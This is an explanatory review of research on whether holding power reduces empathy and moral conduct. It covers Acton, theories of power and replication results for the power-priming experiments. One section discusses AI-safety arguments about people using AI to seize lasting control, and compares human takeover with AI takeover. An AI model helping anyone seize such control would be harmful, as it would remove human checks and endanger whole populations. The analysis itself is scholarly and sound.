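# Does holding power reduce empathy and moral behavior?

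## Power, empathy and the question of whether rulers change

The saying that power corrupts means that gaining control over others causes people to care less about them or treat them worse. The idea is much older than psychological research on it. In the multidisciplinary review *On power and its corrupting effects*, Tobore (2023) traces it from Plato to Lord Acton, the nineteenth-century English historian who gave it its best-known wording. Plato wanted to keep important offices away from people likely to misuse them and let only those with a well-developed sense of justice hold power, which assumes that they would remain just in office.

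### Acton's letter

Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" on 5 April 1887, in a letter from Cannes to Mandell Creighton, a historian of the papacy whose latest volumes he had reviewed. The *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* shows that they were arguing about how historians should judge the dead. Creighton had described the later medieval papacy as tolerant and enlightened. Acton replied that the popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had built the Inquisition, with its own tribunal and its own laws, and that this outweighed everything else about them. Before the line about power, he also rejected what he took to be Creighton's rule, that historians should presume in favour of popes and kings. He wanted historians to presume against holders of power, and more strongly the more power they held, because the law could not reach such men while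 they lived and historians had to judge them afterwards.

VQR, an American literary quarterly, points out that people who quote Acton's maxim that power tends to corrupt invariably drop what follows. "Great men are almost always bad men", Acton went on, even when they have only influence, and more so once authority has corrupted them. He thus believed both that the great were bad already and that office made them worse. He measured neither, and his examples do not separate them. He had heard that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and that William III ordered the destruction of a Scottish clan. Both monarchs saw their victims as threats to the throne, so these could equally be crimes that the position seemed to demand. Acton used the maxim only to condemn rulers, but the historian Herbert Butterfield, in a text in the online library Eliohs, noticed that it could as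 easily excuse them, because if power would corrupt anybody, the corrupted man is partly its victim.

### The human-nature floor

The question now also matters to some writers on AI, who expect that one person or a small group could use AI to take control of a country or the world, and that nobody could then remove them. One answer to how bad this would be, called the human-nature floor, is that ordinary human cares, which even rulers share, limit how bad a future ruled by a few humans could be.

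Its clearest statement is *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, an essay online by April 2026. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what a person would want if they already had whatever they wished for, felt no pressure to hold on to power, and could become wiser and learn any fact. The essay points out that Putin has friends, almost certainly loves some people and wishes them well, shares most people's sense of beauty, and, as far as he is a patriot, wants his country to prosper. It infers from cares like these that the vast majority of people, including bad actors, would on reflection want a world full of flourishing beings. The essay holds a future shaped by Putin's wishes to a low standard, comparing it with an empty future or one shaped by inhuman values, and does not claim that he would choose as well as a kinder person.

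Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) accepts a similar premise, that most humans like happiness, games, love and friendship, but doubts that a person who seized power would be typical.

The floor holds only if a ruler has ordinary cares and keeps them. The Putin essay discusses who reaches the top and what they have to do to stay there, but not whether decades of ruling change what a person cares about. If they do, then evidence about ordinary people, or about the ruler as a young man, sets the floor too high or too low.

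### What the terms mean

Psychologists mostly define power as a kind of control. *Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008) defines it as unequal control over resources that somebody values. The resource can be unpleasant, so a boss who hands out the worst tasks has power too. Power also depends on what people want. Picking the team for a prestigious project gives a manager power only over the employees who want to join it. Magee and Galinsky treat influence and resistance as possible results of power, not as part of its definition, so someone can have power without giving an order or meeting resistance.

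Power is control over resources or outcomes that other people care about, whether or not the holder uses it. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, prefer to define it as having the discretion and the means to impose one's will. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, answers that anyone who can impose their will on people they haven't persuaded must control something those people care about, so the two definitions cover much the same cases.

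*It's All About Power*, which tests a German questionnaire on the sense of power, describes it as the perception of one's ability to influence others. Tost points to evidence that some people with real control feel powerless, while others feel powerful by temperament, whatever post they hold. This difference matters because many experiments manipulate the feeling of power. In power priming, a researcher makes participants feel powerful for a short time, usually by having them recall an occasion when they had power. Applying the results to a president in his second decade of rule requires a further argument.

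Status is the respect and esteem that other people give and can withdraw. A retired judge may have high status but control nothing. Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* summarises a 2003 theory by the psychologists Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson. They also distinguish power from authority, which comes from an institutional role, and from dominance, which is behaviour aimed at getting power.

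"Empathy" covers several abilities and feelings. Perspective-taking means working out what another person sees, knows or thinks. Empathic accuracy means correctly judging what that person thinks or feels. Empathic concern means feeling for someone in need and wanting their situation to improve.

A café can show all of these at once. Dana draws up the weekly rota, so she has power over the staff, even in weeks when she changes nothing. She doesn't feel powerful, because the owner often overrules her. Luis, the longest-serving barista, has status because everyone looks up to him, but he controls nobody's hours. When Sam, a new waiter, asks for Saturday off, Dana uses perspective-taking to realise that he cannot know two others have already asked. She shows empathic accuracy when she correctly judges from his voice that he is frightened rather than annoyed. If she also feels for him and wants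 his weekend to go better, she has empathic concern. But she could read him perfectly, feel nothing, and use his fear to get a double shift out of him. Her conduct is also separate from her feelings, since she could share out the Saturdays fairly without any warmth.

Tobore likewise treats lower concern and poorer reading of emotions as separate claims, though under one heading. The human-nature floor depends mainly on concern. A ruler who cares about his subjects but misreads them can do enormous harm, though good information might correct him. It would do much less to change a ruler who understands them and doesn't care.

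### Four explanations for bad conduct

If powerful people behave worse than others on average, they may have been worse before they gained power, which would be a selection effect. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a May 2026 post, suggested that people rising to power repeatedly have to choose between hurting someone and losing a chance at more power, so the nice ones fall behind. Another commenter objected that this rewards a willingness to hurt people, not enjoyment of it, just as baseball players have to run to get on base but the ones who love running don't necessarily win. The difference matters because a callous ruler and a sadistic one would want very different futures. Forethought expects selection to be especially strong among people willing to take over the world, and thinks they are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism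 and psychopathy).

Power may instead have changed their values, which is corruption in the strict sense. On this explanation, an official who used to feel for the people in the waiting room gradually stops caring about them, and would not help them now even if helping required no sacrifice.

Perhaps power instead removed restraints on values the rulers already had. Most people restrain themselves because they depend on the goodwill of others and fear punishment. A powerful person needs to worry less about either. In Psych Safety's summary of the 2003 theory, power makes behaviour less inhibited and more consistent with the person's traits. If so, power should make kind people act more kindly and selfish people more selfishly.

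Finally, rulers may have had to commit these acts to keep power. The Putin essay relies on this explanation, which it takes from *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book about how rulers hold on to office. A ruler who depends on a small circle of supporters has to buy off cronies and crush rivals, whatever he would prefer. He would no longer need to if his power were secure, meaning that he had no realistic prospect of losing it. Forethought acknowledges that a person who took over might therefore behave better once in full control.

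The explanations differ on whether and when a ruler's minimum moral standards fall. If selection is the cause, people who gain power have lower standards from the start, and holding power doesn't change them. If power changes values, standards can fall further over the years. If power only removes restraints, some people's standards were always lower than their good manners suggested. Acts that the position requires leave standards unchanged, since they reveal little about what the ruler wants. More than one explanation can also apply to the same ruler. A man who jails his rivals for ten years because he must may come to believe that they deserve it, in which case a required act has changed his values.

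Each pair calls for a different observation:

| Explanations to separate | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|
| Selection or changed values | Measure the same people's concern before and after they gain power. Selection predicts low scores at the start; changed values predict a later fall. |
| Selection or removed restraints | Hand out power by lottery to people who never sought it. If selection is the whole story, their conduct stays the same. If restraints were holding them back, some of them behave worse. |
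| Selection or required acts | Compare successive holders of one office. Selection predicts that conduct follows the person's earlier character. If the office requires the acts, gentle and callous holders both commit them. |
| Changed values or removed restraints | Take the power away and bring the restraints back. If only the restraints had gone, the old conduct returns at once. If values changed, the lack of concern lasts, at least for a while. |
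| Changed values or required acts | Look for new cruelty that does nothing to protect the ruler, such as cruelty to servants who pose no threat. Changed values can explain it and the demands of office cannot. |
| Removed restraints or required acts | Make the ruler's position safer without adding any oversight. Repression should ease if it served survival, and continue if the ruler wanted it anyway. |

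Changed values and removed restraints are probably the hardest explanations to tell apart in practice. Under either one, a person would behave worse after gaining power, so comparing their conduct before and after cannot show which is correct. A researcher would also need to know what the person wanted before gaining power, when acting on it was too risky.

### Splitting a gap into selection and change

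In a hypothetical example, the general population averages 50 on a scale of care for others and stays there. People who seek power average 45 before they have any and 40 after ten years in power.

In year ten, the gap between the powerful and the public is 10 points. Selection accounts for 5 of those points (50 − 45), and change over the decade accounts for the other 5 (45 − 40). A researcher who compared rulers with the public only in year ten would find the 10-point gap but couldn't tell how much of it came from selection and how much from change.

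Even the 5 points of change may not all come from power. Suppose similar people who sought office and narrowly lost fell from 45 to 43 over the same decade, perhaps because of age or disappointment. If the winners would have fallen by as much without office, holding power caused only the other 3 points.

The example also follows the same people throughout, which matters because an average can fall without anyone changing. If half the newcomers instead scored 50 and half scored 40, the average would still start at 45. If everyone who scored 50 then quit in disgust, it would fall to 40.

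### Reading the statistics

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert differences into an effect size. The usual one, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation on the invented scale is 10, the 5-point difference between the public and the power-seekers is d = 0.5. The two groups would still overlap a great deal. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 69 percent of the public would score above the average power-seeker and about 31 percent would score below.

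A study measures a sample, so its estimate is uncertain. A confidence interval is a range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 in 100 of their 95 percent intervals would contain the true effect. A 5-point fall in care with an interval from 1 to 9 is evidence of a real fall, though possibly a tiny one. If the interval ran from −3 to 13, the data would also fit a slight rise.

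A direct replication repeats a study by the same method, usually with new participants, to see whether it produces the same result. If it does, the original result is less likely to be due to chance. But repeating the method cannot show whether it is a good stand-in for real power.

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. Suppose that power has no effect on how much people care about others, and twenty teams test for one. At the usual threshold, about one team will get a statistically significant result by chance. If that result suggests that power corrupts, and a journal publishes it while the other nineteen teams don't publish theirs, readers will see what looks like good evidence for an effect that doesn't exist.

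## Theories of how power affects the person who holds it

Most theories of how power affects its holder start from one of two facts: powerful people have less to fear than others, or they need others less. Which fact a theory starts from hardly matters for an office manager, who is usually a little safer and a little more independent than the staff, but it matters a great deal for a ruler, who may command millions of people and still fear the palace guard.

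### Approach and inhibition

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson published their approach-inhibition theory in 2003, and it dominated research on power for more than a decade, according to Guinote's (2017) review of the field, *How Power Affects People*. The theory draws on an older idea that two systems govern motivation. The approach system moves people towards things they want, while the inhibition system interrupts what they are doing and makes them look out for trouble. Rewards activate the first and threats activate the second. Powerful people encounter more rewards and fewer threats than others do, so power should tilt them towards approach. According to the theory, this puts them in a better mood and makes them notice opportunities more than dangers, judge people quickly, and act on impulses that others would check. For example, a director might joke about a clerk without first checking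 who is listening, as the clerk would before joking about the director.

Four of the theory's twelve propositions bear most directly on empathy and morality. According to these, power makes people more likely to see others as means to their own ends, and it makes their judgments of others more automatic and so more open to stereotypes. It also makes their behaviour more consistent across situations and socially inappropriate acts more likely. Only the first proposition comes close to describing a loss of empathic concern. The last two seem to conflict, since a considerate person who becomes more consistent should become more reliably considerate. But both can be true if most people have some impulses they would do better to restrain.

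Much of the evidence in Psych Safety's summary of the theory is about manners and styles of thinking. Powerful people take second helpings more readily, eat more messily and interrupt more. US Supreme Court justices argued in a more complex way when they wrote for a minority than when they wrote for a unanimous court, though this may be partly because a dissenter has to answer an opposing opinion. The summary also describes a mechanism that relates more directly to concern for others. Powerful people tend to credit themselves for shared successes and blame the powerless for their own circumstances, which gives them less reason to sympathize with the powerless.

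Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, have since tested the theory by meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies. Yin and Smith (2020), in *Power and cognitive functioning*, had already disputed the theory's link between power and automatic thinking. They argue that earlier researchers mostly inferred automatic thinking from habits that people can also adopt deliberately, such as using rules of thumb. When one team measured automatic and controlled thinking separately, power increased controlled thinking and left automatic thinking unchanged. Yin and Smith don't conclude that powerful people treat others better, because a powerful person who decides that somebody is irrelevant to the task still gives that person less attention and may misread them as a result.

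The link between power and pleasure is also doubtful. Guinote describes a study of monkeys that had similar levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation, while they lived alone. After researchers housed them together and a hierarchy formed, the dominant monkeys had more dopamine, but the subordinates gave themselves more cocaine. High rank seemed to increase drive without increasing the appetite for rewards. Some evidence also suggests that powerful people are more willing than others to wait for a larger sum of money. If Guinote is right, a ruler's pursuit of his goals is more dangerous than his desire for pleasure.

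### Dependence and social distance

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling somebody powerful without saying over whom, because a person can dominate a second and be servile towards a third. He treated power as part of a relationship and defined it through dependence:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A also depends on B to some degree, so each has some power over the other. A's advantage is the difference between A's power over B and B's power over A.

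Suppose Dana draws up the rota at a café and Luis, a barista there, needs the shifts. Say his dependence on her is 6, and hers on him is 4 because only he can work the espresso machine. Her power advantage is the difference, 2. If the owner then buys a machine that anyone can use, her dependence drops to 1 and her advantage rises to 5, although she controls the same shifts as before. Emerson also defined the cohesion of a relationship as the average of the two dependences, which here falls from 5 to 3.5.

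The psychologist Susan Fiske's power-as-control model of 1993 links dependence to attention. People have limited attention, and they direct it at those whose behaviour they need to predict. An employee studies the boss's moods because the boss decides on the pay rise, while the boss has much less reason to study the employee's. Fiske gave two further reasons why powerful people might neglect subordinates: they are too busy, or they have dominant personalities and don't want to attend to them. An overworked official might start noticing people again when the workload eases, and a dominant personality probably predates the position, but the lack of need continues for as long as the person holds power.

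But people also pay attention to others for reasons besides need. In *When Power Does Not Corrupt* (Overbeck and Park, 2001), participants played high-power and low-power roles by email, and those in charge were better at telling the others apart as individuals. This could change when the task directed their responsibility towards the organisation. Feeling responsible for people may therefore produce some of the attention that comes from needing them in Fiske's model.

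In *The social distance theory of power*, Magee and Smith (2013) propose that the person who needs the other less feels more distant, and so makes less effort to work out what the other is thinking and responds less to it. Distance also makes people think more abstractly, so a president may think about "displaced persons" where a mayor thinks about the family sleeping in the school gym. Magee and Smith also criticised approach-inhibition theory for what it cannot predict and for the limited direct evidence for its mechanism.

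Evidence now conflicts on the middle step of Magee and Smith's chain, in which power makes people feel distant from others. *Power Increases Social Distance* (Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues, 2012) reported five experiments that support this step. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2024), a team that also included Lammers, reached a more complicated result in *Psychological Power Increases the Desire for Social Distance but Reduces the Sense...*. If they are right, powerful people might want distance from others and yet feel close to them.

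These accounts explain attention better than they explain concern. Parents have almost complete power over a baby, who can neither repay nor threaten them, yet they attend to it constantly. Emerson could answer that parents who love a baby do depend on it, since he counted love, respect and "ego-support" among the things for which one person can depend on another. But if dependence includes wanting someone's love or happiness, a ruler who depended on no one would be uncaring almost by definition. A ruler who just didn't need anyone's labour or protection could still love his daughter and want the crowd to cheer.

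Emerson's theory also suggests that the weaker side in an unequal relationship can respond by learning to want less, finding what it wants elsewhere, or banding together so that the stronger side has no one else to deal with. It can also give the other side status, so that the stronger side comes to value something only the weaker side can provide. A ruler with no practical need of his subjects might still depend on them for admiration.

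### Focus on current goals

Guinote argues that powerful people neglect others because power focuses them on their goals, rather than because of distance. In her account, power makes people pursue whatever goal is most important to them at the moment with more energy, and ignore what doesn't serve it. In one study, powerful participants paid more attention than powerless ones to information about work on a working day, and to social information on a day off. In another, participants in charge of a simulated organisation paid more attention to their subordinates when the organisation was centred on people than when it was centred on products. Overbeck and Park's email study also fits this pattern.

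Guinote also notes that power doesn't necessarily change how important a goal is to a person. A president who ignores refugees during a trade negotiation may care about them as much as ever, and a visit to a camp might bring the concern back. But high office seldom makes other people's feelings a top priority. In a survey of business managers' goals in 15 countries, growth of the business consistently came first and its continuity second. For a ruler, the equivalents would presumably be a stronger state and the survival of the regime. Guinote's account leaves open whether a person still has a concern after neglecting it for thirty years.

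### Kipnis on successful influence

The psychologist David Kipnis thought that using power changed people. In his account, a manager who controls pay and jobs has less need to persuade people, because she can give orders, promise a rise or threaten a transfer. When they comply, she credits her own control rather than their effort or goodwill. She concludes that they would not have done the work by themselves, so she thinks less of them and prefers to keep away from them. MacLellan (2013) recounts in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* that supervisors in Kipnis's 1972 experiment showed much of this sequence. Kipnis later reported that leaders who used more autocratic methods were less likely to see their subordinates as self-motivated.

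The manager cannot easily discover her mistake. If Dana threatens to cut Sam's shifts and he then arrives on time, she cannot tell whether he would have been punctual anyway. She would have to stop threatening him to find out, and she has little reason to stop because the threats appear to be working.

Kipnis's theory comes closer than Fiske's to describing a real change in values, because power holders end up feeling contempt for subordinates, which could outlast the job. The effect also depends more on how people use power than on how much they have. A president who mostly persuades might avoid it, while a supervisor who regularly threatens a staff of six might not.

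*Power corrupts, but control doesn't* makes a similar distinction between power over others and control over one's own life, and attributes corruption only to the first. A recluse with a private income, for example, needs almost nobody and commands nobody. The dependence theories predict that he will pay little attention to other people, but Kipnis's theory gives no reason to expect that he will despise them.

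### The power paradox

Dacher Keltner, one of the psychologists behind approach-inhibition theory, later described a "power paradox" in *Why Leaders Must Give Away Power in Order to Keep Influence* (2016). He argues that people gain power through empathy, fairness and generosity but lose those habits once they have it, and that their selfishness then leads to their fall from power.

An evolutionary argument supports the first half. Among humans and our closest primate relatives, weaker members of a group can form alliances, which makes it hard to rule by strength alone. *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power* (Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) argues that groups therefore give power to people who advance the group's interests, then use gossip and reputation to restrain them.

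Their early tests don't quite measure this. In a fraternity and a sorority, the more extraverted students rose higher in their peers' ratings of influence, prominence and respect. But extraverts can be sociable and assertive without being generous, and respect and prominence are closer to status than to power. Keltner also blurs the two in his book *The Power Paradox*, writing that groups reward people who serve the greater good with "status and esteem" (quoted in Berkeley Science Review, 2017). According to Guinote's review, dominance is the trait that best predicts a rise to power, although empathy and good listening also help.

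The two halves of the paradox need separate evidence, the first about who rises to power and the second about how those people change afterwards. Suppose that future leaders start at 55 on the invented scale of care for others, where the public averages 50, and fall to 50 after ten years in power. Both halves are then true, but a researcher who compares leaders with the public in year ten will find no difference.

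The paradox also depends on a group being able to take power back. In a passage that The Marginalian (2016) quotes, Keltner describes lasting power as a privilege that other people must keep granting. Someone who seized a country by force may never have had to show any generosity to gain power. If nobody could remove him, he might lose whatever generosity he had without the eventual loss of power that Keltner describes.

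### Power as an amplifier of character

On a rival view, power in itself makes people neither better nor worse. People's behaviour usually depends heavily on their circumstances, including what others think and the risk of annoying them. Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2008) argue in *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* that power weakens these pressures, so people act more on their own dispositions. A deputy prison governor who would like to treat prisoners gently may go along with a harsh superior for years, then treat them gently once he gets the top job. Galinsky and colleagues cite an experiment in which power made people who focus on others' needs more generous and people who keep track of favours more selfish, though the two groups behaved alike without power.

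If power only amplifies a person's existing character, a ruler's conduct depends nearly entirely on who gains power, and his earlier character is a good guide to how he will behave. Guinote agrees that power makes people express themselves more, but thinks it brings out whichever part of the self is active at the time, including passing moods and aims. Long-standing values are often active, which gives a ruler's behaviour some stability. Still, the same man could be tender at a hospital bedside and pitiless in a security briefing an hour later, and he would be expressing his real self both times.

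Galinsky and colleagues also found that power can change what people believe. They asked participants to argue for a position they opposed, and those with power felt they had more choice about doing so. Acting against one's beliefs is more uncomfortable when it seems voluntary, and people can relieve the discomfort by changing the belief, which the powerful participants tended to do. A ruler could come to believe in this way that the rivals he had to jail deserved it. In that case, power would change a person's character as well as amplify it.

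### Security and the amount of power

The theories agree more about the effects of having a lot of power than about the effects of being unable to lose it. A dictator facing a coup may control an army but could lose power, while a judge with life tenure controls rather little but is very hard to dismiss.

In approach-inhibition theory, insecurity restrains the powerful. Psych Safety lists threats to a hierarchy's stability, along with accountability, among the things that limit disinhibition, so a ruler who feels safe should behave worse than an equally powerful one who doesn't. The dependence theories lead to the same prediction for a different reason, which is that a ruler who fears removal needs his generals and cronies and has to think about what they want.

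According to Guinote's evidence, people who see their power as unstable or illegitimate watch others' emotions more closely, but they also tend to assert their power more harshly. Teachers and other caregivers who feel powerless punish more. A frightened ruler may therefore watch the people around him mostly to find traitors, and making him safe could make him both less observant and less cruel. People who have power but feel that they lack it react in much the same way, so a ruler whom nobody could remove might stay harsh for as long as he thought someone could.

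| Theory | Prediction for a ruler who depends on no one and cannot be removed | What security adds to the amount of power |
|---|---|---|
| Approach-inhibition | He acts on impulse, sees people as means and breaks social rules more often. | It makes him worse, because threats had restrained him. |
| Dependence and social distance | He pays little attention to what others think or feel, unless he still wants their love or admiration. | It makes him less attentive, because he no longer needs supporters to survive. |
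| Guinote's goal focus | He pursues his current goals hard and notices mainly the people who matter to them. | It makes him less watchful and less harsh. His care for others depends on which goals replace survival. |
| Kipnis's theory | He comes to despise his subjects if he rules by orders, rewards and threats. | It has no effect of its own, unless it changes his methods. |
| Power paradox | He loses any generosity that helped him rise, and no fall follows. | It takes away the group's means of correcting him. |
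| Amplified character | He acts more caringly if he was caring and more callously if he was callous. | It strengthens either tendency, because he has nobody to please or fear. |

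## Laboratory experiments on perspective-taking and empathy

Most experiments on power and empathy use power priming, which makes people think about power without giving them any. One group of students writes about a time they had power over someone, and another writes about a time someone had power over them. Both groups then take a test that seems unrelated. Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee introduced this recall task in 2003, and many researchers have used it since. Its main advantage is that researchers assign students to the groups at random. The groups should therefore be alike at the start, so a selection effect can't easily explain a difference between them afterwards.

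### The 2006 experiments on perspective-taking

The best-known results come from *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006), which reported four experiments and a correlational study. In the first experiment, 57 students wrote about either having power or lacking it, then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. They could draw it to read correctly from their own point of view, which made it backwards to anyone facing them, or to read correctly for the onlooker. About 33 percent of the students who had recalled having power drew it for themselves, compared with 12 percent of those who had recalled lacking it. Only about a dozen students in the whole experiment drew it that way, so the gap, though large, rests on few people.

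The next experiment tested whether people allow for what somebody else doesn't know. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, describe how 42 students wrote the essays, did two filler tasks and then imagined going to a fancy restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. The meal was poor, and the colleague emailed the friend that the place was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew that this was sarcasm, but the friend didn't know about the meal. Students who had recalled having power expected the friend to find the message less sincere, rating it 3.74 on average against 4.84 in the other group (d = 0.77). They seem to have been more likely to forget that the friend hadn't been at the meal. Experiment 2b, which also involved knowledge that only the participant had, produced a result in the same direction.

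In the last experiment, participants judged emotions from pictures of people's expressions, and those who had recalled having power made more mistakes than a control group. In the correlational study, people who generally felt more powerful also tended to take others' perspectives less, though a correlation can't show which came first.

Naming the emotion on a face tests only empathic accuracy. Galinsky and colleagues took participants' mistakes on this task as a sign that power hinders empathy, but none of the four experiments measured whether participants felt sympathy for anyone or wanted to help.

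### Replications of the message and the letter E

Ebersole and colleagues tested whether students who take part in experiments late in the semester give different results from those who take part early. They repeated ten known effects with students at 20 institutions in the United States and Canada, and most of the ten with an online sample too. From the 2006 paper they repeated the restaurant message experiment (2a) but not the letter E experiment. Among 2,969 participants, those who had recalled power gave an average sincerity rating of 3.75, and those who had recalled powerlessness gave 3.80 (d = 0.03, 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.10).

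The original experiment was so small that its interval ran from 0.12 to 1.41, and the new interval lies entirely below that range. If the true effect were 0.10, the top of the new interval, about 54 percent of the low-power group would score above the average member of the high-power group, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

Boredom is unlikely to explain the near-zero result. The same participants showed a large Stroop effect (d = 0.88), meaning they were slower to name the colour of a word when it spelled a different colour. The effect of power was also no larger among participants who wrote longer essays, and the team had asked the original researchers for their materials and advice. Participants did eight computer tasks in random order in about half an hour, so the essay may have had less impact than it would have had alone. But it would have to lose nearly all of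 its impact to explain a result so close to zero.

In 2006, the high-power group averaged 3.74, almost exactly what both groups averaged in the repeat, while the low-power group averaged 4.84. If the repeat shows how people ordinarily answer, the students who recalled having power in 2006 may have been typical, and those who recalled powerlessness may have been unusually good at remembering what the friend didn't know. That could be an effect of recalling powerlessness, or it could be luck, since there were only about twenty students in that group. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the samples were different and ten years apart.

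Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) ran a smaller test of the letter E task, reported in a conference poster, *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*. They repeated the task in person and adapted it for online participants in the United States and Britain. The American online sample showed a difference in the same direction as the original, but the other two didn't. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and 1 means the odds are equal. The original percentages of 33 and 12 give a ratio of about 3.6, or 0.28 with the groups reversed, and both values are well outside the new interval. A smaller effect is still possible. If 12 percent of people who recall powerlessness draw the letter for themselves, the interval allows for up to about 20 percent among those who recall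 power.

So a few minutes of remembering power almost certainly doesn't have a large effect on either task, and it may have no effect on the message task. There seems to be no published direct replication of the experiment with pictures of expressions or of experiment 2b. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the failed repeat in Many Labs 3, but the atlas omits the 2017 poster, so it could have missed other work too. After two disappointing repeats of other experiments from the same paper, it would be unwise to put much weight on these two.

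### Listening to a stranger's distress

Empathic concern is harder to study than perspective-taking because it requires someone to suffer, or at least to describe suffering. In *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008) put 118 students in same-sex pairs of strangers, seated about two feet apart, and asked each to describe an event from the past five years that had caused them great emotional pain. Nearly a third talked about death or terminal illness, and others about break-ups or their parents' divorce. Each person spoke for about five minutes while the other tried to understand, and both then rated their feelings.

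This study measured participants' general sense of power with a questionnaire beforehand, rather than using essays about power. The questionnaire included statements such as "I can get people to listen to what I say". Among listeners who felt less powerful, compassion rose with the speaker's distress (a standardized slope of 0.31), and so did their own distress (0.36). Among those who felt more powerful, neither rose; the slopes (−0.19 for compassion and −0.02 for distress) did not differ significantly from zero. Less intense stories can't explain this, because independent raters judged that the more powerful listeners had heard more intense ones.

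The more powerful listeners weren't obviously worse at noticing distress. The correlation between speakers' reported distress and listeners' estimates of it was 0.22 for more powerful listeners and 0.24 for less powerful ones. The more powerful listeners therefore showed less concern but similar accuracy, which is nearly the reverse of the 2006 claim.

But with 118 people, the study couldn't show that power affects what listeners feel without affecting how accurately they read speakers. Both correlations are low, so neither group read the speakers well. In a second test, the link between speakers' real distress and the distress listeners perceived was somewhat weaker among powerful listeners (β = −0.14), though not significantly so. The corresponding result for listeners' own distress was significant but only slightly larger (β = −0.20).

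Van Kleef and colleagues thought motivation best explained the result. People who felt powerful were less interested in getting to know their partner or making friends. When the researchers controlled for this difference in interest, the speaker's distress no longer predicted how the less powerful listeners felt. Speakers also felt less connected to powerful listeners. This fits the theories that people make less effort with others when they need them less. It also makes the result less troubling, because a student who already has plenty of friends may not want another but could still care a great deal about the ones he has.

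Heart recordings showed that as the speaker's distress rose, powerful listeners had an increase in respiratory sinus arrhythmia, a variation in heart rate with breathing that reflects the calming influence of the vagus nerve. Van Kleef and colleagues suggest that these listeners were damping their own emotional reactions. This evidence is more speculative, but if their interpretation is right, the powerful listeners did feel something in response to the speaker's distress.

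The main difficulty is that the study measured how powerful people felt instead of assigning them power. People who generally feel influential may have been cooler towards strangers long before they had any influence, and they reported less compassion than the others even before the conversations began. Being hard to upset might also help a person gain influence, and Van Kleef and colleagues similarly suggest that people who show less distress appear stronger and so keep their rank. The study also mostly compares students who felt fairly powerful with students who felt very powerful. The average score on the seven-point scale was 5.19, and a score one standard deviation lower was 4.26, still above the midpoint.

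There seems to be no direct replication of this study, which is a pity because, of the studies in this section, it comes closest to addressing the main concern for the human-nature floor.

### Brain stimulation and motor resonance

*Power changes how the brain responds to others* (Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi, 2014) seemed to give a physical basis to the idea that power reduces empathy. The researchers studied motor resonance, in which watching somebody act activates some of the same brain networks as performing the action. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, participants wrote about having power, being in someone else's power, or what they had done the day before. They then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers applied transcranial magnetic stimulation, a magnetic pulse through the scalp.

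A pulse over the motor cortex, the area that controls movement, makes a muscle twitch. The twitch is larger when the area is more excitable, so the method gives a momentary readout of excitability, as Obhi described it in an interview with the Rubin Museum. If seeing a hand squeeze a ball prepares the viewer's own hand to squeeze, the pulse should produce a larger twitch than it does at rest. This increase was smaller in people who had recalled having power than in people who had recalled being powerless.

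Nobody in the video was suffering, and the experiment didn't measure whether participants cared about the person with the ball. A boxer needs to respond quickly to an opponent's movements but may be trying to hurt him, and a mother can be heartbroken by a letter from her son without seeing anyone move. Motor resonance may help people understand what others are doing, and perhaps feel close to them, but a weaker motor response isn't the same as less compassion. Inzlicht himself put more weight on motivation. *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014), an article in the student newspaper The Varsity, reports his view that everyone has the mental capacity for empathy and that using it depends on wanting to.

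A larger twitch isn't enough evidence to call a response "motor resonance", because a more alert viewer might twitch more in every muscle. *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram*, a later study that Obhi supervised, points out that researchers also need to record from a muscle not involved in the action. The study hadn't done this, so it claimed only that motor cortex output differed between people with large and small followings.

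The Varsity's article mentions a recommendation to repeat the 2014 experiment with more people, but there seems to be no direct replication. The nearest tests measure behaviour. *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements* (Farmer, Carr and colleagues, 2016) describes five experiments in which participants pressed a key with one finger while a hand on the screen moved either the same finger or a different one. People are usually slower when the fingers don't match, because they have a slight urge to copy. Two of the experiments changed participants' power, one through a card-choosing task and the other through writing. Neither changed the urge to copy, and the statistics favoured no effect over the predicted one.

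In *Exploring Online and Offline Social Hierarchies*, a doctoral thesis from Obhi's laboratory, Farwaha (2021) found the opposite among adults from the local community, with high-power participants copying less. The difference might come from the sample, which was broader than the usual student one, or from the details of the task. Until someone outside the laboratory repeats the experiment, the two results together provide little evidence either way.

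Whether powerful people copy others' expressions may also depend on whom they are looking at. Farmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which powerful participants smiled back normally at people with little power but not at other powerful people. This is the opposite of what we would expect if power simply stopped people from responding to those with less of it.

### Responses to other people's pain

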